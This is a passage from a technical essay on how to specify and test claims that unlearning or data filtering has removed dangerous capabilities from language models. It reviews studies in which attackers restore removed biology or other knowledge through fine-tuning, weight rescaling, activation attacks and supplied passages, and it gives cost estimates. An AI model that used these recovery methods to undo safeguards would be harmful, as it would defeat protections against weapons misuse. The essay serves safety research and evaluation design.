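With a retrained reference, a removal claim means that the forget set no longer gives an attacker any advantage. The model may keep everything that the remaining data teaches. To build the reference, the developer has to repeat the whole training run for each new forget set, which *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes as often impractical. *Position* accepts substitutes if the developer explains what each one does and doesn't approximate. If the forget set entered during fine-tuning, the developer can repeat only that stage. Otherwise, the developer can retrain a smaller model, or use the strongest checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) that predates the forget set.

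These substitutes can mislead. An early checkpoint also lacks everything harmless that the model learned later, so the treated model may outperform it for that reason alone. A small model may lack the capability whether or not it was trained on the forget set, so comparing against it provides little evidence about what the forget set contributed.

A full retraining run can also mislead people who expect the retrained model not to answer. According to *Position*, a correctly retrained model may invent plausible answers because it no longer has the evidence for true ones, or it may answer correctly because copies or paraphrases of the deleted text, or independent sources, remain in the training data. *Position* counts both as proper behaviour because unlearning is a claim about the influence of particular data, not a promise to withhold an answer. That is reasonable when someone withdraws permission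 to use a document, but a developer who worries that a model can help to make a weapon wants to prevent correct answers whatever their source.

### When the target is a capability

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) separate data removal from capability control and consider unlearning most viable for data removal. They describe targets of increasing difficulty. A developer can easily identify a particular record, but needs more effort to trace general knowledge spread over many documents. Knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts is harder to deal with, such as the details of a software vulnerability, which a defender also needs. The hardest targets are capabilities that arise when a model combines several basic skills, so that no particular training examples account for them.

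The first problem with the retraining definition is the forget set, F. When a person withdraws a record, F is part of the training data, D. But a set of texts about biological weapons may be a sample that somebody collected to represent the topic. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set a "partial" proxy for what people want to remove, because similar information may exist elsewhere in the training data. If none of the texts in F occurs in D, then D without F is still D, and retraining produces another copy of the original model. Taken literally, the definition then lets a developer who has done nothing meet the removal claim.

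Jia and colleagues tested how far forgetting extends beyond the forget set. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-3-8B on twelve fantasy novels and their fan fiction, then used a standard unlearning method to make it forget one of the novels. They chose a novel published after the model's original training so that the model could not have known it before fine-tuning. They then tested the fan fiction based on that novel, using a method that estimates whether a model has trained on a given text. The further a fan-fiction sentence was from the novel in the model's internal representation, the less forgotten it tended to appear.

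In a larger experiment, they produced 18 treated models from three language models, three forget sets and two unlearning methods. For each forget set, they generated new sentences to which the original model assigned higher probability after fine-tuning on that set, but which were far from the set in the model's representation. They scored the forget set and the new sentences with seven common measures of unlearning. In 61.1 per cent of cases, the two average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation, and the new sentences mostly looked less forgotten.

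This is good evidence against using forget-set scores to judge whether a model has lost a capability. It is weaker evidence that the treated models fell short of retraining, because Jia and colleagues judged measures that need a retrained model too expensive and left them out. A model retrained without the novel but with the fan fiction would still contain a good deal of information about the story. That is acceptable if the aim is data deletion, but it is a failure under the broader aim that Jia and colleagues study, which is to erase everything that could be learned or derived from the novel. Whoever writes the specification has to choose between these aims before anyone can interpret the score.

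Even if the forget set contains every dangerous document, a model retrained without it may still learn the dangerous capability from harmless documents. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may reconstruct a security exploit from basic programming concepts, or a chemical synthesis from knowledge that it needs for ordinary chemistry. If the retrained reference model can do this, a model could satisfy the removal claim and still be dangerous.

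The capability can also return through the prompt. The removal claim permits the treated model to do whatever the reference model could do with a pasted Korean grammar, but the specifier can detect leftover knowledge by varying how many pages of grammar the models get. Suppose the reference model needs fifty pages to translate a letter and the treated model needs only five. The treated model has evidently kept some Korean, even if both fail without a grammar and both succeed with all fifty pages. The removal claim can cover this difference if its budget counts the material an adversary puts into prompts as well as the material used for fine-tuning.

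### References defined by topic, by ability and by what is public

Training on a filtered corpus, as in *Deep Ignorance*, requires a rule for recognising the topic instead of a listed forget set. A removal claim then means that the treated model is no more useful than one whose developer filtered out the topic from the start. Producing this reference model requires building the filter and doing a full training run, but it can be reused for every later intervention on that topic.

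The quality of the filter determines how strict the claim is. If the filter misses dangerous documents in a less common language, the reference model learns from them, and the treated model is allowed to know as much. If it removes too much, the reference model may lose ordinary biology, and a utility clause measured against that model will allow the same damage in the treated model. A developer should publish the filtering rule and estimates of how often it errs in each direction.

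The reference model can be an otherwise comparable model of the same size that never had the capability. The claim then means that an attacker gets no further with the treated model than with the reference. Matching the size matters because a smaller model may learn new tasks more slowly, which would make the treated model look worse than it is. The developer may be able to borrow a suitable model instead of training one, but a borrowed model will still differ in its training data and style. A distinguisher could recognise it by its style, so it is of little use for a suppression claim, but it may serve for a removal claim, which concerns only the target capability.

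It is hard to establish that the borrowed model never had the capability. A low score doesn't prove it, because another developer may have trained the model to suppress the capability. Such a reference would regain it quickly under fine-tuning, which would make the claim easy to meet. The specifier therefore needs to know the model's training history. Even then, two models that fail the same test may need different amounts of training to pass it, for example if one lacks only the final step of the chemistry and the other lacks all of it.

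The last candidate replaces the reference model with whatever anyone can already obtain, such as textbooks, search engines and models with public weights. The removal claim becomes

Pr[A(weights of T) passes K] ≤ Pr[S(public tools on date d) passes K] + g.

This variant is new, but it resembles Godin and Lamontagne's idea in that it doesn't count what the world already has against the developer. It addresses whether releasing T would make matters worse. The developer doesn't have to train anything, but must measure what a determined person can do with the public tools, which may take experiments with people. T will look more dangerous than it is if testers underrate those tools, and safer than it is if they overrate them.

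A claim of this kind doesn't show whether the intervention worked. If a public model already produces good Korean, the untreated bilingual model passes. The standard also weakens over time, because each release adds to the public tools against which developers judge the next one. If each release may raise the attacker's chance of success by up to g, ten releases in a row could raise it by as much as 10g, even though every developer kept to the limit. Fixing the date d prevents this drift, but the comparison then grows out of date.

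Claims that use another reference should also include public tools. A real attacker can combine T with a search engine, so the simulator should have the search engine as well as R. Otherwise the comparison would attribute the search engine's help to T. If T with the search engine still does better than R with the search engine, the difference is due to T.

### One reference, many training runs

Training the reference model R starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. *Position* therefore defines the reference as a probability distribution over the models that training could produce. The output of an unlearning method is random too. *The Unseen Threat* gives the example of adding random noise to every weight. More noise makes the model less dependent on its training data but may also make it less useful.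 In the removal claim, the probability on the reference side should cover the randomness in training R as well as the simulator's random choices.

Weights also don't reliably show which data produced them. Thudi and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights, or even identical ones, since computers store numbers with limited precision. They call such datasets forgeable. This is possible because each small training step typically depends only on the average of the changes computed from the examples in a batch. For a single weight, a batch whose examples give changes of 1 and 3 has the same effect as one whose examples give 2 and 2. By choosing suitable batches throughout training, a developer could arrive at the original model's weights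 without using the forget set.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that closeness of weights is the wrong basis for defining unlearning. They would require a procedure with the right properties and auditable evidence that the model owner carried it out. Cohen and colleagues reject one consequence of this view, that a definition is defective if it ever lets a company do nothing. They think a company has nothing to undo if a person's data had almost no influence on the model.

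The forgeability result shows that a certain outcome is possible, while the (ε, δ) definition concerns how likely each outcome is. Batches chosen to imitate the original model might almost never come up in ordinary random training, so the two distributions can still be far apart. However, an auditor who holds a single set of weights can't see a distribution. This is a serious problem for a company that must prove it deleted someone's data. It matters less for a removal claim, because identical weights are equally useful to an attacker whatever their history. But a developer could still cheat by choosing batches that make the reference model turn out close to the original, so the specifier should fix the training procedure and the source of randomness before anyone sees the results.

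A developer can learn little from a single retrained model, because training runs vary. Suppose five runs on the English half of the data give models that need 400, 450, 500, 550 and 600 steps of fine-tuning to reach a given level of Korean, and the treated model needs 480. The treated model looks resistant next to the 400-step model and looks as if it has kept some Korean next to the 600-step model, though it is well within the range of the five runs. If the treated model comes from the same distribution as k independent reference models, it will be the fastest of the k + 1 to reach that level with probability 1/(k + 1), leaving ties aside. This happens half the time with one reference model, and the developer needs 19 to make it as rare as one time in twenty.

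Few developers will train a large model 19 times, but one reference model can still expose a gross failure. If the treated model recovers in 10 steps and the retrained one in 500, chance is an unlikely explanation, and repeated runs at a smaller scale can show how much variation to expect. A close match shows only that, on the tests the developer ran, the treated model resembles one possible outcome of retraining. The benchmark TOFU, which *Position* credits with using a retrained reference, applies a statistical test to the two models' scores on a set of questions. Adding questions makes the comparison of those two models more precise, but doesn't show how another training run would have turned out.

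## Stating the adversary's access and budget

The guarantee in a removal claim depends on the adversary's powers as much as on the choice of reference. Some adversaries can only type prompts, while others can download the weights, alter the model's activations as it runs, and train it further on their own data. A model that withstands every adversary with one level of access can still fail against adversaries with more.

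### Four levels of access

The weakest adversary sends prompts and reads the replies. A slightly stronger one also sees the output probabilities, which the model assigns to every possible next token. Suppose a treated model replies "I don't know" to every question in Korean but always ranks the correct answer second. An adversary who sees the probabilities can recover every answer, even though the replies reveal none of them. A suppression claim therefore has to specify whether the distinguisher sees only the text or also the probabilities.

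That example is invented, but the choice also affects real comparisons. *Deep Ignorance* compares data filtering with circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a model so that its internal activity is scrambled when a forbidden topic comes up. Circuit breaking held up better than filtering against prompts that contained sample questions and answers, but filtering did better on average against prompts that the testers had optimised using output probabilities. A developer who tested at only one of these levels of access could pick the wrong defence for the other.

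An adversary with the weights can also alter the model's internal activity while it runs. Such attacks were surprisingly effective against the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* on a multiple-choice test, but not when the model had to rate each possible answer separately. The paper's tentative explanation is that the attacks brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. If so, the higher score is weak evidence of biology knowledge, and the test K in the removal claim needs to be specified as carefully as the adversary.

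The strongest adversary has the weights, training data and computing time. The data need not be dangerous to undo some safeguards. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models knew no more about biological threats than before. Because some interventions fail even against harmless data, a developer can make a useful claim about an adversary who has no Korean text. The claim would also cover the many users who fine-tune a model for innocent reasons and might undo a safeguard by accident.

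A specification that lists several powers should say that the adversary may use them together, because a model can withstand each one separately and still fail against the combination. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering protected models against fine-tuning, but the filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but even with both defences, no model withstood an adversary who fine-tuned it and then supplied the passage.

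### Identical outputs, different weights

A guarantee about output probabilities can fail against someone who has the weights. The clearest evidence is the copying experiment by Lee and colleagues, who trained the 100-million-parameter bilingual model to imitate the English-only one. The training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' outputs, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The copying covered the whole distribution over next tokens, not just the chosen text. By the end, the divergence was close to zero on both English and Korean, yet the bilingual model then quickly relearned Korean.

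In the arithmetic version, the reference model trained for the same 1,000 steps as the original, with more English text in place of the multiplication and division. The original could again copy the reference almost perfectly.

The original model had a head start in relearning at every learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each update. This advantage came from the weights it already had, not from the copying, since the student that started from random weights had the same teacher and also reached a divergence near zero, but had no head start. Comparing outputs on the kind of text used for copying could not have revealed the advantage.

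This suggests keeping the model's outputs but replacing its weights. Developers already make smaller, cheaper models by distillation, which trains a student model to copy a teacher's outputs. A developer who wants to avoid retraining has no perfect reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used teachers already treated with one of three ordinary unlearning methods. Students that started from random weights relearned the target much more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data. The results depended on the quality of the teacher. In arithmetic, the least successful teacher scored 62 per cent on the operations it was meant to keep and 6.8 per cent on those it was meant to lose, compared with 80 and 1.3 per cent for a better one.

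Distilling into random weights is expensive because the student has to learn everything again. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the teacher's weights without discarding them completely:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + αβ × random noise.

Distillation then repairs the damage. If α is 0, the student starts with the teacher's weights and whatever remains hidden in them. As α approaches 1, the student has less to start from, so it needs more training to recover its useful abilities, but an attacker also finds it harder to bring back the target. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as retraining with perfect filtering and used 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. The developer also had to label only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, rather than every document as perfect filtering requires.

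That result comes from small models and attacks of at most 500 steps. When Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, the model relearned hazardous knowledge more slowly but scored 4.88 per cent lower on MMLU on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and usefulness. The researchers think they distilled for too short a time, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the model's original training data. That is plausible, but they haven't shown that the savings carry over to large models.

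### Recovery time and certificates

Relearning curves like these show how one set of attacks performed. A developer who wants to promise that recovery will be slow needs a statement about all the attacks in a family. In symbols, the recovery time that Rosati and colleagues define is, for released weights θ and an attack A,

τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε.

Here θₜ is the weights after t updates, L is the error on the attacker's target data, and ε is the level of error that counts as recovery. E is the average over any random choices in the attack. Specifying A requires stating which weights the attacker trains, with which algorithm and step size, and how the attacker samples the data.

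A certificate is a lower limit on this time that someone can calculate from the released model:

B(γ(θ)) ≤ τ(θ; A) for every attack A in the family.

The quantity γ(θ) is a measurement of the model, such as how much its outputs reveal about the target, and B converts the measurement into a guaranteed minimum number of updates. An experiment can't establish that minimum. If the fastest of five attacks takes 400 updates, the recovery time for the family is at most 400, and a sixth attack might need only 20.

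A certificate based only on a model's outputs can't guarantee that the model will take a long time to learn the target, even if those outputs reveal no information about the target. Rosati and colleagues show that many different settings of the weights give exactly the same outputs, but some of them learn much faster than others.

Adding a second weight b to the one-weight model described earlier, which outputs ax and starts at a = 0, shows the effect. The model now outputs abx, the correct answer is still x, and the attacker trains only a. Each update changes a by an amount proportional to b, and the model multiplies that change by b again in its output. With a step size of 1, each update therefore multiplies the remaining error in ab by 1 − b². If b is 1, a single update removes the error. If b is 0.1, each update multiplies the error by 0.99, so reducing it to a tenth takes 230 updates.

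Before the attack, both versions output 0 for every input. Any measurement based on outputs gives the same γ for both, so the certificate has to promise the same number of updates for both. The promise must be true of the fast version, so it can't exceed one update. In general, if γ is the same for all equivalent versions of a model, the certificate can promise no more than the recovery time of the fastest:

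B(γ(θ)) ≤ the smallest τ(θ′; A) among all versions θ′ equivalent to θ.

The limit matters in practice because an attacker with the slow version can convert it to the fast one, or use a step size 100 times larger, so its 230 updates provide no real protection. A certificate of this kind could still be useful if someone proved that every equivalent version is slow.

Rosati and colleagues tested the same effect on a small classifier attached to a language model with 160 million parameters. They released fourteen versions that had identical outputs and differed only in the scale of one set of weights. At full scale, the median attack needed one update to reach 70 per cent accuracy. At 0.02 of full scale it needed 306, and at 0.015 none of the five runs succeeded within 500. Raising the step size to compensate would restore the fast recovery exactly, except at a scale of zero, where this attack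 can't change the output at all. In one run on BERT-Tiny after unlearning, switching to an equivalent version cut recovery from 280 steps to 25.

The order of training can also change recovery time without changing what the weights contain. In a simplified model that Rosati and colleagues analyse, there is a single weight θ, which is also the output. It starts at 0. The training data consist of one secret example, whose label Y is either 1 or −1, and some safe examples with the label 0. Suppose there are three safe examples and each update moves θ halfway to the label:

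- If the secret example comes last, θ stays at 0 until the final update and ends at Y/2.
- If the secret example comes first, θ moves to Y/2, and the safe examples then halve it three times, so it ends at Y/16.

In both cases, the sign of θ reveals Y, so the weight contains the same one bit of information about the secret. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes on the secret example, and each update removes a tenth of the remaining distance between θ and Y. θ comes within 0.4 of Y after three updates if it starts at Y/2, and after nine if it starts at Y/16. A model that was never trained on the secret would start at 0 and also take nine updates.

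On this test of recovery time, the model that saw the secret first is just as resistant as one that never saw it. But anyone who looks at the sign of its weight learns the secret without any training. The removal claim detects this because its adversary may do anything with the weights within the budget. If the test K is to name Y, the adversary always passes, while the simulator sees only a 0 and passes half the time. This gap of 1/2 would go undetected if the budget allowed only fine-tuning.

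### Deep Ignorance and the dispute over its models

*Deep Ignorance* provides the best-known evidence that filtering makes recovery slow. It trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious vocabulary, or between 8 and 10 per cent of the documents. A weaker version added a second program, which checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The full two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training did.

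The main attack fine-tuned the models on scientific text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted it better than models with circuit breaking, and by the paper's account they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best earlier defences. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, so the researchers left out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

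Rosati and colleagues downloaded the unfiltered model and the one with the strongest filter and attacked both again. They also made rescaled versions, which had the same outputs but learned at different speeds. In the attack, they trained every weight by plain gradient descent for 293 updates on 1,172 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, and held back another 100 for testing. They ran it three times on each version, with the training questions reordered each time. The averages were as follows.

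| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model did as well as the unfiltered one on the training questions. Slowing down the unfiltered model made it look more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original resistance results are "simply artifacts" of how the developers happened to represent the models, and that filtering may do little or nothing to prevent tampering.

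The experiment does undermine one use of the original results, which is to treat the difference in recovery speed between two released models as a measure of how much dangerous knowledge each contains. An attacker can change that speed by rescaling the weights in a single pass, which takes little compute. A dishonest developer could also rescale an ordinary model to make it look resistant. So a claim about recovery time has to cover attackers who rescale the model first.

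The evidence does not establish the broader conclusion. On the held-out questions, which better test whether a model has learned the subject, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0 per cent and the unfiltered model 60.0. With only 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about five percentage points from the choice of questions alone, so the experiment cannot settle whether a gap remains. The researchers also sped up only the filtered model. The removal claim requires comparing the fastest version of each, since the simulator may rescale its model just as the adversary may, and the unfiltered model might pull ahead again in that comparison.

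The two studies also used very different attacks. *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned on scientific text and tested whether the model could then answer questions. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned on the questions themselves, using all of WMDP's biology section, including questions that a model can answer by guesswork. The filtered model scored 45.3 per cent on held-out questions, about what it would get by always picking the longest answer, so it may have learned how to take the test more than it learned biology. Results from 293 updates of plain gradient descent also give little evidence about what happens over 10,000 steps or with other training algorithms, whose response to rescaling needs its own analysis.

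Rosati and colleagues are more careful in their discussion, where they limit the finding to these runs and this budget and say that filtering can still be useful, which is the better reading. The original experiment is still good evidence that the filtered models resisted the attacks its researchers ran. It never guaranteed resistance to other attacks, and the new experiment gives a concrete reason not to treat it as if it did.

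### Steps, tokens and dollars

The 10,000-step attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one full attack costs about 50 US dollars. They describe this as the cost of reversing the filter, but *Deep Ignorance* presents the same attack as the largest one its models withstood, so it is safer to treat the figure as the cost of running the attack. A model that withstands 10,000 steps but no more is protected only from people who can't spend 50 dollars, can't get suitable text or don't know how to fine-tune a model.

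Maiwald and colleagues measured how much compute recovery takes in models that work with proteins instead of words. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins and counted a model as recovered when it performed as well as the unfiltered model of the same size. For the largest model, the recovery that needed the most compute took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). That is 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor, at a cost of 47 to 79 dollars. These are ranges because they tested the models only at intervals during fine-tuning.

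Recovery took more compute in larger models. On a comparable test, it took less than half an exaFLOP for a model with 150 million parameters and between 4.1 and 4.6 exaFLOPs for one with 650 million. Filtering also did more damage to larger models' performance on viral proteins. Both trends would help a developer if they continued. Even at the largest size, though, recovery cost less than 80 dollars, and the attacker lost only a little performance on other proteins.

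Step counts are particularly hard to compare. Each step of the attack in *Deep Ignorance* processed about 30,000 tokens, while each step in Maiwald and colleagues' attack processed 262,144. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that researchers measure attacks in tokens, steps, computing and effort, with no standard procedure. It warns that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and says it is still unclear whether attackers would struggle to obtain the training data. A budget in dollars is easy for a policymaker to understand but goes out of date as computing gets cheaper, so a specification should give the amounts of data and computing as well as the price on a stated date.

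The level that counts as recovery can matter even more than the unit. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to improve on filtering by also training the model against the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous topic and removed the documents most related to it, which made up 20 per cent of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They counted how many tokens of medical research text an attacker needed to lower the model's prediction error on such text to that of an unfiltered model.

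At about one billion parameters, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and just over 20 times as many, 2.09 million, after the combined treatment. With an ordinary unlearning method applied after filtering, the attacker needed only 0.15 million. The combined treatment's advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 4 times at 224 million and 13.5 times at 521 million. The trend is encouraging, though Glarou and Jaggi reduced the strength of the treatment at the largest size and trained only one model for each setting. The treatment also made the models worse at biology, though much less than at medicine.

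The 2.09 million tokens are about 20 times the 0.10 million after which filtering alone failed, but only 0.010 per cent of what the model had seen in pretraining. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted an attack with 300 million tokens, about 3,000 times as many as filtering alone resisted here. The studies used different models and subjects, but they also tested recovery differently. A model can probably improve its predictions of medical prose quickly by picking up the style and vocabulary, without learning enough medicine to answer questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's results, the model with the combined treatment was still worse at medical questions than the filtered one at the end of the attack, long after both had caught up on medical text. The two results for filtering can therefore both be accurate if they refer to different levels of recovery.

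Glarou and Jaggi also found that a model's error before an attack is a poor guide to the effort needed to restore its performance. In one comparison, letting the two kinds of training step share the running averages that the training algorithm uses to adjust its updates raised the model's error on medical text by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when the averages were separate. Someone with only query access would have thought that the model trained with shared averages had lost far more medical knowledge. But almost all of its extra error disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning, and the two models needed nearly the same number of tokens to recover.

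### What the attacker has to preserve

An attacker may also have to keep the model useful. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests for models trained to refuse harmful requests. The adversary has full access to the weights and succeeds if the model complies with more harmful requests while losing no more than 10 per cent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This condition prevents a tester from presenting a ruined model as dangerous, much as the utility clause in the removal claim prevents a developer from presenting one as safe.

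Hossain and colleagues' results show why an attack should be required to preserve the model's general ability. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores replies from 0 to 1 according to how fully they comply and how specific and convincing they are. When they dropped the requirement and looked only for the attack with the highest harmfulness score, one model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 per cent to 18. The model would comply with almost any request, but it probably couldn't have given much practical help. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker may not need to preserve general ability. Someone who wants help with a single task could accept a model that is useless for everything else, so a specification for a narrow danger should test competence at that task instead.

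Even with the condition, all 21 models failed. At least one of the nine attacks raised each model's harmfulness score above 0.74. Five of the models had extra defences against tampering. The most effective of these defences reduced the worst score by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from 45 per cent to about 18 per cent before any attack. The condition measures the attacker's losses from the defended model's starting point, so a specification also needs the developer's utility clause to cover damage caused by the defence itself.

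According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, developers often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while outside testers have found that the best last for only several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues show how the choice of adversary can produce such a difference. They limited one attack to 64 steps and made only 2 per cent of its training data harmful, then tuned a defence called Booster against it. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every defence and model compared.

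Both results are correct, and a developer could honestly publish the first as a guarantee against an adversary with 64 steps and very little harmful data. But if a summary omits those limits, readers may think the result covers anyone who downloads the weights.

The budget should also cover the search for a good attack. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each combination of attack and model and reported the most harmful result. An attacker who has to find those settings must run all 40 trials, but once somebody publishes them, the next attacker needs to run only one. The removal claim is cautious because it covers every adversary within the budget, including one who knows the best settings from the start. A developer who wants to count the search effort as protection has to say so in the claim and explain why the settings will stay secret.

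## Choosing which differences count

Two models can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with safety, such as the length of the words they use or which weights store the same facts. A specification therefore has to state which differences count against the treated model, as well as limit the adversary's resources. In cryptographic terms, the specifier chooses a class of distinguishers. Harmless models will fail because of irrelevant differences if the class is too strong, and models that still have the dangerous capability will pass if it is too weak. Research on unlearning provides an example of each mistake.

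### A game in which every difference counts

Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, propose a very strict standard called computational unlearning. A method meets it if no efficient adversary can tell the treated model from a retrained one. The definition is a security game modelled on the usual games for encryption. For the bilingual model, it works as follows:

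1. The challenger tells the adversary which training and unlearning procedures it will use.
2. The adversary chooses the training data, here the English and Korean text.
3. The challenger trains the original model O on all of it and gives O to the adversary.
4. The adversary chooses the forget set, here the Korean half.
5. The challenger applies the unlearning procedure to O to produce the treated model T. It also trains a reference model R from new random weights on the remaining data.
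6. The challenger tosses a coin to decide the order in which it presents T and R.
7. The adversary guesses which is which, and wins if it is right.

Anyone can win half the time by guessing. The method achieves computational unlearning if no efficient adversary can win with probability more than negligibly above 1/2. The adversary's advantage is twice its probability of winning, minus 1, so a win rate of 60 per cent is an advantage of 0.2.

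In the weight-access version, the adversary receives the weights of both models at step 6. In the query-access version, it can only send them inputs and read the outputs. The adversary has the weights of the original model O in both versions, so even with query access it can compare each candidate with O.

Brimhall and colleagues acknowledge that few real adversaries would know so much, but argue that a method which withstands this adversary also withstands weaker ones. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a game with a much weaker adversary, which sees the outputs of only one model and no weights. It must decide whether the model unlearned a given example or never trained on it.

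The strict game has the advantage that nobody has to list the dangers in advance. If a method passes, T is no more useful than R for any purpose that an efficient test can check. Otherwise the adversary could carry out the attack on both candidates, apply the test, and identify T by its better results. Passing the game would therefore be strong evidence for a removal claim.

### Experiments on image classifiers

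Brimhall and colleagues played the game with ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. They tested four unlearning methods. The first trains the model to behave like an untrained one on the forget set. The second is meant to reverse the training updates that involved images in the forget set, and the third shrinks the weights that hold the most information about those images. The fourth, certified deep unlearning, has a mathematical limit on how much its result can differ from a retrained model.

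The adversary used two scores. The first came from membership inference, which estimates from a model's outputs whether it trained on a given image. Designers of unlearning methods often try to minimize this score, but the treated models often scored lower than a model that had never seen the images, so the adversary could distinguish them. The second score was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a candidate's outputs and those of O on slightly noisy copies of the forgotten images. Treated models usually stayed much closer to O than retrained models did.

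In the first experiment, Brimhall and colleagues ran 128 trials, each with a different random forget set. The adversary won more than 60 per cent of the time at every forget-set size, and more often as the forget set grew. A 60 per cent win rate over 128 trials has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the weakest of these results show only a modest advantage. The adversary won every time, with either score, when the forget set was an entire class of 5,000 images, the case closest to removing a whole topic from a language model.

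A second experiment tested certified deep unlearning with 1,000 forgotten images and five noise levels, the powers of ten from 0.00001 to 0.1. Using the divergence score, the adversary won all 128 trials at every level. This doesn't contradict the certificate, which limits the difference between T and R. T can stay within that limit and still resemble O more than R does, and the adversary has O for comparison. T's score rises with the noise and should match R's somewhere between 0.001 and 0.01, where this test would work less well. The researchers tested no levels in that range.

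### Why a deterministic method fails

Training runs vary, but an unlearning method can be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. Brimhall and colleagues prove that such a method cannot achieve computational unlearning if training is random.

The adversary has O, the forget set and a description of the method, so it can run the method itself and obtain its own copy of T. It then compares this copy with the two candidates. If T and R differ, only one candidate matches the copy, and the adversary wins. If T and R happen to be identical, both match and the adversary has to guess, so it wins half the time. Let p be the probability that T and R are identical. The adversary's probability of winning is

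(1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2,

and its advantage is 1 − p. For the advantage to be negligible, retraining would have to produce exactly T almost every time, which is impossible if training can lead to many different models. With millions of weights, p is practically zero and the adversary almost always wins. Rounding differences between computers may prevent an exact match, but the adversary can choose whichever candidate is closer to its copy.

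The published proof gives a looser bound of 1 − p because it doesn't count wins by guessing. Suppose training produces one of two models with equal probability, and T is one of them. Then p is 1/2, and the published bound guarantees a win rate of only 1/2, which is no better than chance. The exact rate is 3/4. The theorem is correct, but proving it for cases like this requires the tighter calculation.

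Brimhall and colleagues classify certified deep unlearning as deterministic, though they describe its main parameter as the magnitude of the noise it uses. If the method draws new noise each time it unlearns, the theorem doesn't apply to it, and the experiment is the only evidence against it. Randomness doesn't guarantee success either. They show that adding differentially private noise to the outputs is one way to meet the query-access version, but it makes the model useless.

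Oddly, the theorem implies that a procedure can fail the game even if it produces a model trained on no Korean text. Suppose a developer discards O and trains a new model on the English text alone, using a published seed (a number that fixes all the random choices in a program). The adversary can repeat the run with the same seed and recognise the result, so the procedure fails with an advantage close to 1.

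### Descent and danger

The seed example suggests a broader objection, which Brimhall and colleagues do not raise. The game penalises any sign of how a model was made. Most unlearning methods start from the weights of O, and for these the easiest sign to find is that T descends from O. Descent is not dangerous in itself, and research on tracing models suggests that it is very hard to hide.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses weights to test whether two models were trained independently. Reordering a network's internal units doesn't have to change what it computes, and random starting weights make every order equally likely. Two models trained from separate starting weights should therefore match unit by unit only by chance, but a fine-tuned model largely keeps its parent's order. Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama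 2 architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of these models had been trained on 750 billion tokens beyond its parent, more than a third of the parent's original training, which changes a model far more than ordinary unlearning does.

These tests are valid regardless of what the models learned. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if both trained on the same data or one learned to copy the other's outputs. Suppose a developer distils the original bilingual model into a student that starts from new random weights. The student would produce Korean, yet a test for descent should find it unrelated to O. The same test would reject a treated model that had lost all its Korean but kept the order of its units.

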